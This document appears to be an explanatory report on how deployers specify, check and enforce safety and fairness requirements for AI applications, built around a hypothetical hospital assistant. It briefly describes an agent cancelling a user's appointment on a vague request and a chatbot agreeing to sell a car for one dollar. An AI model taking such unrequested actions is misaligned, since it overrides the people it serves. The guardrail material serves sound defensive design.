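# Specifying and meeting the safety and fairness requirements of a particular AI application

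## What is the difference between a safe model and a safe application?

An AI application is a product with a model inside it, such as a chatbot on a bank's website, a program that sorts job applications, or a tool that drafts a doctor's letters. The organisation that runs the product often builds it on a general-purpose model trained by another company, such as OpenAI or Google, which does not know most of the model's uses. People who use the product or are affected by it need it to be safe and to treat them fairly. What safety and fairness require depends on the product, and so does how to check that it meets those requirements.

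A *model* is the trained program that turns an input, such as a patient's question, into an output, such as a reply. An *application* is a system deployed for a stated purpose. It consists of the model, its instructions, the tools it can operate, the safeguards around it, the users and the staff's procedures. The organisation that makes the model is the *developer*, and the one that builds it into an application is the *deployer*. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under the Act, models are essential components of AI systems, but they need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the distinction matters legally, because laws of this kind seek to place different duties on the providers of models and of systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system more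 broadly, to include review processes, purchasing practices and staff incentives. The broader definition is more useful for questions of safety, because many failures start in those places.

### One output, two settings

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop held at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, offers no single definition of safety. The workshop's participants agreed that the harm an action does depends on its context. For example, someone can mop up water that a robot spills in a laboratory, but the same spill is more dangerous in the home of a person who needs assistance, who may slip on it with nobody near. Scale also matters, because a fleet of autonomous cars that all make the same unsafe choice through a fault in their shared software does more harm than one bad driver. The meaning of "safe" depends on the type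 of system too. For a generative model it may mean free of hallucinations (fluent statements that are false), and for an autonomous aircraft it may mean avoiding collisions.

The puddle example also applies to text. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer gave the ordinary, sensible advice to eat a bit less, walk more, weigh yourself once or twice a week and measure your waist every fortnight. The researchers then considered this answer alongside the invented profile of a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. For her, weighing and measuring can trigger a relapse. The answer did advise people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only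 after all the instructions.

To measure the effect, Kempermann and colleagues had another language model, OpenAI's o3, rate each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once knowing nothing about the user and once with a full profile. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 (safe). With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored 3 (somewhat unsafe). When the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question, the models' new answers to these users scored almost 4, which still left a gap of about a point.

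The direction of this result is believable, but its size is much less so. No clinicians or financial advisers validated the ratings. The scoring instructions let the judge mark an answer one point lower for a highly vulnerable user and one point higher for a user with strong resources, so part of the gap may come from these instructions.

An application's *deployment context* consists of its purpose, users, permitted actions and setting, the people it affects, and the law that applies to it.

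### One message through a hospital's assistant

A hypothetical hospital offers its patients a website assistant that answers questions about visits and procedures and books, moves and cancels appointments. The hospital is the deployer, and it rents a general-purpose language model from a developer that knows nothing about the hospital's clinics. One evening a patient logs in, writes that her calf has been sore since her knee operation last week, and asks whether she can move Wednesday's check-up to Friday.

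Her message first reaches an input filter. A *filter* passes or blocks an input, an output or an action, and this one makes two checks. The first compares the message with the hospital doctors' list of emergency phrases, such as "chest pain" or "can't breathe". If it found a match, the filter would withhold the message from the model, show the patient the emergency number and alert the duty nurse. This check is a *symbolic guardrail*, a safeguard that enforces an explicit rule in program code. The second check uses a small classifier to estimate whether the writer is trying to talk the assistant out of its instructions. This is a *learned guardrail*, which relies on a trained model. Neither check finds anything, so the message goes to the model.

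The application now sends the model the hospital's standing instructions (use plain language, give no diagnosis, name no doses), the patient's appointments and her message. The model cannot change the calendar itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request to the booking system to move the check-up to Friday at ten. Code in front of the booking system checks that the appointment belongs to this patient and that the slot is free, makes the change and returns a confirmation. The model then drafts a reply telling the patient that the check-up is now on Friday at ten and that she can mention her calf to the surgeon then. An output filter searches the draft for diagnoses and doses, finds none and releases it.

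The application also writes each step to a log. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) kept this kind of log for more than 10,000 runs of a research assistant, recording the inputs, outputs and intermediate tool steps of each so that they could see where in the chain an attack took hold. Each morning a nurse at the hospital reads the conversations that the software has flagged and a random handful of the others, but the conversation about the calf is in neither group.

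Calf soreness after a leg operation can be a sign of a blood clot, which a doctor needs to see the same day. The assistant has given the patient a reason to wait until Friday. Yet the code correctly compared the message with the list, the model followed the instruction not to diagnose, the booking system moved the right appointment, and the output filter didn't miss any doses. Kroll and colleagues draw this possibility from safety engineering, where researchers have long studied accidents in which no component failed. Engineers there call safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts interact and can't be determined by examining each part separately.

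The hospital wanted the assistant never to delay urgent care. That is a *requirement*, a statement of what the application must or must not do, but no part of the chain could check it in that form. A *specification* states a requirement precisely enough that somebody can check behaviour against it. For example, the hospital could have specified that if a patient who had surgery in the past six weeks reports new pain or swelling in a leg, the reply begins with the surgical ward's phone number and the application alerts a nurse within ten minutes. (The six weeks and ten minutes are illustrative.) If the hospital had written this down, the input filter could have looked up the date of the operation.

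### What each safeguard does, and when

A *safeguard* is any component or procedure that helps to meet a requirement, so the nurse's morning reading is a safeguard, just as the filters are. Most evaluation happens before the first patient arrives. The hospital sends the assistant test messages and counts how often its behaviour meets the specification. The NSF workshop's participants considered testing crucial for critical systems, though it gives no formal guarantee and the test cases may not resemble real use closely enough. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 250 tools and resources for model developers and concluded that the field needed more ways to evaluate whole systems in context, rather than only the outputs of models.

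Filtering acts during the conversation, either on the patient's message before it reaches the model or on the draft reply before it reaches the patient. It can stop a single bad reply before anyone reads it. A *monitor* checks the application against a specification for as long as the application runs. For instance, it might measure each week the share of patients with pain after surgery who received the ward's number, and alert staff when that share drops. The weakness of monitoring, according to *Science of Safe AI*, is the lack of ground truth at run time. On the evening in question, nobody at the hospital knew whether the patient had a clot, so no monitor could have marked the reply as wrong on that basis.

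A filter can err by passing something harmful, which is a *miss*, or by blocking something harmless, which is a *false block*. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 1,000 messages that arrive in a week describe an emergency. The emergency filter stops 18 of them and misses two. It also stops 49 of the other 980, perhaps including one from a patient who wrote that her chest pain had gone. Although the filter has caught 90% of the emergencies, almost three quarters of the 67 messages on the duty nurse's screen are false blocks. The doctors could lengthen the list of phrases, but that would probably add false blocks as well as reduce misses, and a nurse who has read dozens of false alarms may respond late to a real emergency.

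Whether a filter has made an error depends on the standard used to judge it. The filter handled the sore calf correctly according to the doctors' list, but it did not meet the patient's needs.

### Why a well-behaved model does not settle the matter

Choosing an excellent model may not be enough to make a hospital's application safe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) performed alone and when used by members of the public, in a study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of somebody falling ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. When given a whole scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using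 the same models on the same scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, who could use web searches or any other method, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using models. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The models also made clear errors. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the models told one to lie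 down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended the Australian emergency number to a participant who was not in Australia.

These models are old, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than worrying about their own health, so the percentages will not carry over to a hospital with a current model. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used the models, and this finding may last longer.

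A good record in another application is also weak evidence. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by telling regulators that it had performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, but nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Tools add another way for an application to fail. Ghosh and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera imagine a user who asks an assistant to plan the day efficiently, only for it to cancel the user's doctor's appointment. The hospital's assistant can also cancel appointments. The failure comes partly from how the model interpreted a vague request and partly from its permission to cancel without asking first. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes model-level failures, which concern how a model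 interprets and pursues a goal, from system-level failures, which are weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts.

Conversely, a flawed model can be part of a safe application. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes a language model that may produce hate speech, paired with a detector that blocks it. The model's documentation should then mention the flaw, and the system's documentation should mention the protection, which depends on how often the detector misses hate speech. OpenAI made the same distinction when it released two models for anyone to download in 2025. It called *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) a model card rather than a system card because others would build the systems, and it warned that some of them would have to add their own safeguards. At the hospital, the clearest example is the booking code, which rejects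 a request to cancel another patient's scan even if an error or a trick leads the model to make one, so the model's behaviour hardly matters for that one requirement.

Researchers disagree about how far safety depends on the application. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, while work on frontier models usually focuses on dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as instructions for making bombs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with the engineers in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing. An email that lures someone to a fraudulent page reads like an ordinary email, and the model that writes it has no access to the page. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails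 at all. A model without context will therefore help some criminals and refuse some harmless people.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about deliberate misuse. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they grant that it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on flawed medical advice. A short reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket claims that safety is or is not a model property, and holds that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context. In the hospital's case, the two views differ little. The hospital should find out whether the model has learned that a sore calf after surgery is a warning sign. But only the application can supply the information from the hospital's records that this patient had surgery last week.

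### Who bears the errors

An assistant that does well on average may still serve some patients badly. Fairness, in its simplest form, concerns how errors and benefits are distributed among patients. If most of the patients the emergency filter wrongly blocks are those who write in a second language, they wait for a nurse while everyone else books in a minute. They also face most of the danger if most of the emergencies the filter misses are theirs.

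Kroll and colleagues cite a well-known model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients there spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice that their choice of measure hid it. The hospital could make a similar mistake if it judged its assistant by the number of appointments booked, because patients who gave up after a false block would not be counted.

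## What must a requirement state before anyone can check it?

Suppose the hospital's assistant, which until now named no doses, may now quote them from leaflets that the pharmacists have approved. Everyone agrees that it must not give wrong doses. A month later, two people read the same logs and disagree about whether the assistant met this requirement, because one counted only dangerous doses as wrong and the other counted every dose that differed from the leaflet. The requirement doesn't define a wrong dose or state how many would be too many.

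*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) illustrates what a checkable requirement contains with an example from automated driving. A self-driving car is required to move into the right lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. This safety requirement specifies the people at risk, the conditions, a quantity and a limit.

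A specification for an AI application needs to state eight things: the harm and its severity, the people at risk, the users and actions covered, the operating domain, the quantity to measure, the risk budget, the confidence required, and the response to a violation. This list combines ideas from safety engineering and from research on AI agents (models that act through tools) and probabilistic contracts.

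### From the harm to the response

Khlaaf separates a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm, from a *risk*, which combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. The specification should state the severity because it determines how strict the other parts should be. For example, the hospital may want a tighter limit on doses that differ from the leaflet for a blood thinner than for a skin cream, because a wrong dose of blood thinner is far more likely to kill.

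The person at risk is often someone other than the user. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct stakeholders from indirect ones. For an agent that manages a calendar, the user is a direct stakeholder and the other people invited to a meeting are indirect ones. When a mother at the hospital asks about her child's medicine, the child bears the consequences of the answer. Khlaaf's checklist adds the people whose data a system uses and a long list of protected characteristics, including language.

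The hospital could specify which users and actions a rule covers by borrowing a format from *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026). *VEPA* describes each action of an agent by its actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. For example, company policy may allow an agent to email a project update to an authorised manager but not to an outsider, and the two actions differ only in recipient and authorisation. If the available information does not settle a field, the entry is "unknown". The hospital then has to decide what the assistant should do when, for example, the user could be either a patient or a relative.

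A requirement must also state the quantity to measure. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* that each concrete application needs precisely defined requirements with corresponding metrics. If the metric is a rate, the requirement must specify the denominator. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations in a month, answers 1,000 medication questions and states a dose in 400 of those answers, and two of those doses are wrong. The error rate is 1 in 5,000 conversations, 1 in 500 medication answers or 1 in 200 answers with a dose. The assistant would meet a limit of "1 in 1,000" only if the rate were measured per conversation.

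The *risk budget* is the highest rate of a stated failure that the specification allows. Khlaaf explains that engineers of safety-critical systems decide how much risk they will tolerate from a hazard, then set a target for the safeguard against it. The target is a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the safeguard fails when it is needed. Khlaaf warns that tolerable risk is hard to determine for machine learning, because nobody can quantify its failures as engineers do for control systems. The hospital will therefore have to set its budget partly by judgement. If it knows how often its own telephone nurses misstate a dose, it could at least compare the budget with that rate.

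Besides a budget, the requirement must state how sure the hospital must be that the assistant keeps to it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of contract, taken from earlier work on agents, that holds with probability at least *p*, with confidence 1 − *δ*, over windows of *k* steps. For a limit of one dose error in 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, *p* is 0.999, *δ* is 0.05 and the window is a single answer. The 95% confidence means that if the assistant's true error rate were above the limit, the test would pass it at most one time in 20.

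Finally, whoever writes the requirement must decide what happens when the application breaks it or is about to. Doshi and colleagues sort an agent's actions into those that software should always block, those it should require, those it may allow without asking and those a user must confirm. Asking for confirmation every time is a poor default because people who see too many requests stop reading them. A limit on a rate also needs a response for when the rate exceeds it. One wrong dose calls for a correction to one patient, but if the rate of wrong doses for a month is above the limit, the assistant may have to stop stating doses and link to the leaflet instead.

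### The conditions under which a promise holds

The remaining part, the *operating domain*, is the set of conditions for which an application has been tested and approved. Engineers of automated vehicles call it the operational design domain. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), it covers the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. Nobody can test every driving situation, so the domain defines which ones the tests must cover. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) notes that existing standards typically rely on ordinary language, which makes them hard to use in automated testing. With a formal definition, engineers can more easily analyse which conditions their tests have covered.

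Khlaaf proposed applying the idea to AI systems in general. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm, and aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than a "generic" aircraft. She argues that a model that companies use in many fields likewise needs a risk assessment for each intended use.

Bensalem and colleagues divide an agent's domain into five configurations. The physical configuration covers geometry, obstacles and movement. The perceptual one covers which sensors are available and what they can detect. The contextual one includes the time of day, who is present and which areas are closed. These three follow the established descriptions for vehicles. Because agents also work inside institutions, they add a governance configuration, for who may authorise what and which policies apply where, and a social one, for restricted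 roles and privacy. Their example is a care robot sent to check on residents in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. A badly lit corridor is still within the domain as long as the robot stays under a speed limit.

All five configurations also apply to an assistant on a hospital website. The physical one includes the device, since strangers in a waiting room can read a screen over a patient's shoulder. The perceptual one includes what the assistant can read. If the records system is down, the assistant can't check whether a patient had surgery last week. The context includes whether a nurse is on duty. Governance includes which leaflets the pharmacists have approved and who may change them. The social configuration covers cases such as a teenager sharing a login with their parents.

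In the scheme of Bensalem and colleagues, software estimates the current state of the world and determines whether that state lies in the domain. Outside the domain, the application restricts its plan or hands over to a person. Inside it, the software still sets an *autonomy envelope*: a level of autonomy, a list of permitted actions and tools, and a limit on how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. The hospital might let the assistant move appointments by itself during the day but let it only collect requests at night.

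The scheme comes from a position paper that uses a robot as its worked example, and no experiment tests whether five configurations are enough. The scheme is also harder to apply to text than it looks. Code can check the clock or the login, but a model has to judge whether a message asks about medication or whether the writer is a worried parent, and it will sometimes get this wrong. A definite yes or no may therefore depend on an uncertain judgement.

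### Three specifications for the hospital's assistant

The table applies the eight parts to three requirements. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Dose limit | Record rule | Language limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | At most 1 in 1,000 answers to medication questions may state a dose absent from the approved leaflet, shown at 95% confidence | The assistant may open only the authenticated patient's record, without exception | False-block rates for English and Spanish speakers may differ by at most 2 percentage points |
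| **Harm and severity** | Too much or too little medicine; possibly fatal | Exposure of medical secrets; serious and impossible to undo | Delayed help; usually minor, grave if the matter is urgent |
| **People at risk** | The patient who asks, or someone in their care | Every other patient | Speakers of the language with more false blocks |
| **Users and actions** | Logged-in patients; answers to medication questions | All users; every request to open a record | Logged-in patients; harmless messages that reach the filters |
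| **Operating domain** | Medicines with an approved leaflet | All conditions | Messages in English or Spanish |
| **Quantity** | Answers with a dose absent from the leaflet, divided by all answers to medication questions | Openings of anyone else's record | Harmless messages blocked, divided by all harmless messages, for each language |
| **Risk budget** | 0.1% | None | A gap of 2 percentage points |
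| **Confidence** | 95% | No sampling; code checks every request | Still to be set |
| **Response** | Correct the answer; above budget, link to the leaflet only | Refuse, log and alert security staff | Review the blocked messages and adjust the filter |

The record rule doesn't need a risk budget because code can intercept the action it governs. As with the booking code, ordinary software compares the file's owner with the logged-in patient before opening the file. Doshi and colleagues recommend such deterministic checks for medical records, where even an unlikely leak may be unacceptable. The dose limit has no comparable check because the assistant writes free text, and software would first have to recognise a dose in it. The language limit is incomplete because the hospital hasn't said how sure it must be about the gap. The hospital may also have few Spanish messages with which to measure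 that gap.

An assistant can also meet the dose limit and still put patients at risk. If a parent asks about a child's medication and the assistant gives the adult dose from the leaflet, the answer complies, although that dose may be dangerous for the child. Conversely, a patient's doctor may have prescribed a dose that the leaflet does not list, and repeating it would count as an error. The limit uses "absent from the leaflet" as a checkable substitute for "wrong", and the hospital has to keep checking how well the two match. The limit also does not require the assistant to be useful. An assistant that answered every medication question with "ask your pharmacist" would never exceed it, so the hospital needs another specification for how many questions the assistant should answer.

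Changing one entry can change the whole requirement. Suppose the users are the hospital's clinicians instead of its patients. Doctors sometimes have good reason to use doses that a patient leaflet omits, so the comparison would have to be with the hospital's prescribing guide. A doctor who acts on a wrong answer may also repeat the error with many patients. The record rule would not work either, because clinicians need to open other people's records. It would have to cover patients in the clinician's care, probably with an exception for emergencies, and omit the words "without exception". Dong and colleagues give a similar example from crime prevention, where a filter that blocks words such as "guns" would stop users from doing their job.

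### Where requirements come from

Each of the three specifications could have a different origin. The record rule would come mainly from the law. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers of sources for a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. International principles from UNESCO and the OECD are at the top, followed by binding European law on AI and data protection, and then guidance from national bodies such as Britain's Care Quality Commission. The principles are too general to check, so the researchers look for a *proxy*, something concrete that can stand in for a principle. For example, asking whether the user assents to a call for help is a proxy for respecting the user's autonomy.

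The requirements also depend on what the application can do. Calinescu and colleagues note that a robot with a camera raises privacy questions, and that a robot that can tell when someone is ill should have a way to call for help. A similar requirement applied to the hospital's assistant once it began reading messages about symptoms.

The dose limit is more likely to come from a hazard analysis. Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers use for aviation and autonomous vehicles. They list the stakeholders and what each values, then turn each value into a possible loss and look for behaviour that could cause it. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar, where it clashes with a work meeting. An AI agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to tell them why. The user valued privacy,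 so the loss is a leak of private information, and the behaviour to prevent is including that information in an email.

The resulting requirement is that emails about a change contain only essential details unless the user authorises more. The researchers turn this into a precise specification that software can enforce: event details are private from people who aren't attending, anything derived from private information stays at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient isn't allowed to see. They chose an agent with one narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that can do anything. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) follows a similar chain from loss to hazard to unsafe action to constraint, and ties each constraint to the point in the code that enforces it.

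The hazards an analysis finds depend on who carries it out. A team of English-speaking engineers might never think of the language limit, but Spanish-speaking patients who have waited for a nurse after a false block would probably raise it at once. Calinescu and colleagues recommend involving users, lawyers, ethicists and regulators as well as developers, and the robot project chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Calinescu and colleagues also consider halting a project a valid outcome if no combination of abilities and rules satisfies the people involved.

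### When two requirements collide

Requirements from different sources will sometimes conflict. For example, a woman might log in, write that her mother, also a patient of the hospital, has fallen and is bleeding heavily, and ask which blood thinner her mother takes. The hospital wants its assistant never to delay urgent care, which favours opening the mother's record, but the record rule forbids it.

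Dong and colleagues examined the guardrail toolkits available in 2024, including Nvidia's NeMo and Guardrails AI. In these toolkits, developers write rules in a special language and the software applies each rule independently. Dong and colleagues object that it is unclear how this approach could handle conflicts between rules, which are common. If each of ten rules can block a reply and none can overrule another, a single rule is enough to block it, so the application gives priority to blocking even though nobody chose that priority. Dong and colleagues call for a principled method that combines logic with decision theory. They expect conflicts to be easier to resolve in a specific setting than in general.

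Since then, researchers have made the most progress on finding conflicts. Nguyen and colleagues define two rules as conflicting if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible event falls under both. Formally, rules *r* and *r′* conflict when *d*(*r*) ≠ *d*(*r′*) and Scope(*r*) ∩ Scope(*r′*) ≠ ∅, where *d* is a rule's decision and Scope is the set of events it covers. Because their rules use fixed fields with fixed lists of values, a program can search for such an event and reject any set of rules that allows one. If somebody had written both of the hospital's requirements in this form, the program would find the conflict before it affected any patient, but it would not determine which requirement should give way.

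Conflicts over timing are easier to miss. The assistive robot of Calinescu and colleagues must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If it finds the user on the floor and the user doesn't assent to a call, it must not call for the next few minutes (four in the list of rules, three in the discussion). If the alarm sounds 30 seconds after the fall, the robot must call within two and a half minutes of the fall, while the ban is still in force, so it cannot obey both rules. The researchers suggest, as one remedy, shortening the ban to one minute so that it always ends before the deadline for the fire call. Read literally, though, the rule would still delay help for an unconscious user, who cannot assent. The researchers' tools also check for rule sets that fail to prevent a known harm or are so strict that the system can't do its job.

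Most organisations write their rules in ordinary language, where conflicts are harder to prove. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. They extracted 405 rules and had a language model look for situations in which no response could satisfy two related rules. The model reported 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks for comments to be added to code that contains an error and wants only the code back. One rule is to leave alone whatever the user didn't ask to change, and another is that code should run.

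*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for contradictions less directly, by giving twelve models more than 300,000 dilemmas. It found 5 to 13 times more violations of the specification where the models disagreed strongly. Xie and colleagues object that models may disagree because of their training, and that a real contradiction stays hidden if all the models resolve it in the same way. For a hospital with a few dozen rules, reading the text for contradictions seems the better place to start.

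Once people have found a conflict, they can rank the rules. The Model Spec gives each section a level of authority, and the higher level wins. These levels don't rank rules within the same level, and 190 of the 405 rules are on the highest one. *Rulebooks*, a method from automated driving, allow a finer ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rule as a function that gives each possible course of events a number for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. One rule may rank strictly above another, as avoiding a collision ranks above using the turn signal, or the two may rank equally. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that two rules may also be incomparable, such as those for the safety of property and the safety of animals. This represents priorities more faithfully than a single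 weighted score, which has to set how much breaking one rule counts against breaking any other.

A drawback of strict priority is that the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. The right order may also depend on the situation. In *ScenicRules* (2026), an ambulance on duty may rank making progress above keeping to its side of the road. Some failures should not be offset by gains elsewhere. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industrial plants, gives no overall score to a system that fails a critical check, however well it does on the rest. Breaking the hospital's record rule is a failure of this kind.

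When neither side should win outright, exceptions or compromises may work better than a ranking. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes hedge clauses, which strengthen or limit a principle depending on the context. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose resolving ethical dilemmas with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Fuzzy logic could suit a choice between a thorough answer and a short one, but it is little use for the record rule, because the assistant either opens the mother's file or doesn't.

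Current evidence suggests that the hospital can't just write down all its rules and rely on a model to resolve conflicts as they arise. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five models built to enforce written policies, and found them far from reliable when rules depended on one another.

The hospital can meet both requirements for the woman whose mother is bleeding, without ranking them, if the assistant shows her the emergency number and alerts the duty nurse, who may open the mother's record on her own authority. This adds an ability, which is one of the revisions that Calinescu and colleagues suggest when rules and abilities don't fit. It works only while a nurse is on duty, so the operating domain has to include that condition. A rule that software enforces perfectly may still be the wrong rule. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that a guardrail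 can create risk through what it excludes, and that accountable people need the information, time and authority to revise the policy or suspend the system. At the hospital, that means naming someone who can change the record rule if it keeps a nurse from a file she needs.

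## How does a written policy become an enforceable rule?

The hospital's handbook might say, "The assistant may cancel an appointment only with the patient's explicit agreement." The quickest way to apply this rule is to copy it into the model's instructions. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces a similar rule from the instructions used in τ-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated airline customers. Before changing a booking, the agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". A model will follow an instruction like this most of the time, but when it doesn't, the cancellation still goes through.

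The hospital could instead put the rule in the code that carries out cancellations. A programmer would then have to decide in advance several questions that the written rule leaves open, and that a receptionist would settle by asking the patient. Does "I can't make Tuesday" count as agreement to cancel? If the patient has two appointments on Tuesday, which one does her "yes" cover? Is a "yes" from last week still valid?

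### Why engineers struggle to build on prose

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues argue in *Specifications* (2024) that this kind of ambiguity holds back the engineering of all applications built on language models. Carmakers can combine parts from different suppliers because each part comes with a description precise enough to test. When the parts are language models described by prompts, engineers can't be sure what they can assume about one part's output when they design another. They also struggle to find which part caused a failure, or to know whether the rest will still work after they replace a model with a newer one.

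Stoica and colleagues separate a *statement specification*, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a *solution specification*, which describes how to check the result. The equation x³ − x = 0 provides both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. The question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" provides neither, because it could mean a flight from Italy to France or a drive from California to Texas, and the person asking can't check the answer from the question alone. The hospital's sentence about cancellations is a loose statement specification, but it has no solution specification because it gives no way to recognise explicit agreement in a log.

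Stoica and colleagues take their remedies from ordinary software engineering. One is to write conditions that must hold before and after a step. For example, a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a recent Chevrolet for one dollar, and a rule that a valid offer must exceed a minimum price would have caught this. Another is to reuse the rules a profession already has, such as a hospital's manuals of standard procedures. They also recognise that ambiguity is useful, because it lets anyone describe almost any task in a few words. Their position paper doesn't test whether better specifications lead to more reliable applications.

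*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence in three linked studies. The first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of AI agents to see how often they state checkable rules. In 49 of them (61%), the designers gave the agent no policy. In one of these, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, though nothing in its instructions puts safety above obedience. Another 19 (24%) stated only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

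Only seven benchmarks had verifiable requirements, and two of them applied theirs only to single tasks. The other five had rules for everything the agent does, and all five tested *domain-specific* agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and tools, such as an airline's booking agent. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. Hong and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people can list the rules in advance when they know what the agent can do. That is encouraging for the hospital, whose assistant has only a few tools, but 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks had no such rules either.

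Contradictions can go unnoticed when no rule is stated. A benchmark for sales software requires the agent to refuse one question about whether a possible customer is "qualified", because answering would breach privacy, but to answer another question with almost the same wording. No rule could fit both. However, the review shows only what researchers test, and a company may have a precise policy that no benchmark uses.

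### From the sentence to the check

To enforce the hospital's sentence, a programmer could put these steps, in simplified form, in front of the booking system (the five minutes are illustrative):

```
to cancel an appointment:
    refuse unless the appointment belongs to the logged-in patient
    refuse unless the appointment is still in the future
    show its date, clinic and doctor, with a Confirm button
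    refuse unless the patient presses Confirm within 5 minutes
    cancel it and show the standard cancellation notice
```

The model can request a cancellation, but it can't press the button that confirms it. The programmer has decided the open questions. "I can't make Tuesday" does not count as agreement to cancel, and each confirmation covers only the appointment on the screen and expires after five minutes.

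The button also removes the need to interpret language. *PROBE* (2026) uses a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies, 16 of which ordinary code can check. During training, a language model judged the other four. These include explicit confirmation, because in a chat somebody has to decide whether the customer's words amount to a "yes". At the hospital, "explicit agreement" now means "pressed the button". Most patients wouldn't mind the difference, but a patient who types "yes, cancel it" has to confirm again, and one who presses the button without reading counts as having agreed.

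Hong and colleagues list six kinds of symbolic guardrail, and the cancellation code uses three of them: API validation, user confirmation and a response template. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) The table gives a hospital example of each, adapted from the paper's airline examples where possible.

| Guardrail | What the code does | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
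| API validation | Checks a tool call against the records before running it | Cancel only if the appointment belongs to the logged-in patient |
| Schema constraint | Rejects model output that isn't in a fixed format | Reject a booking request without a valid date |
| Temporal logic | Enforces an order among actions | Block every tool until the patient has logged in |
| Information flow | Tracks data and keeps it from places where it shouldn't go | Keep other patients' details from reaching the model |
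| User confirmation | Asks the user through fixed software, without relying on the model | Show a Confirm button before a cancellation |
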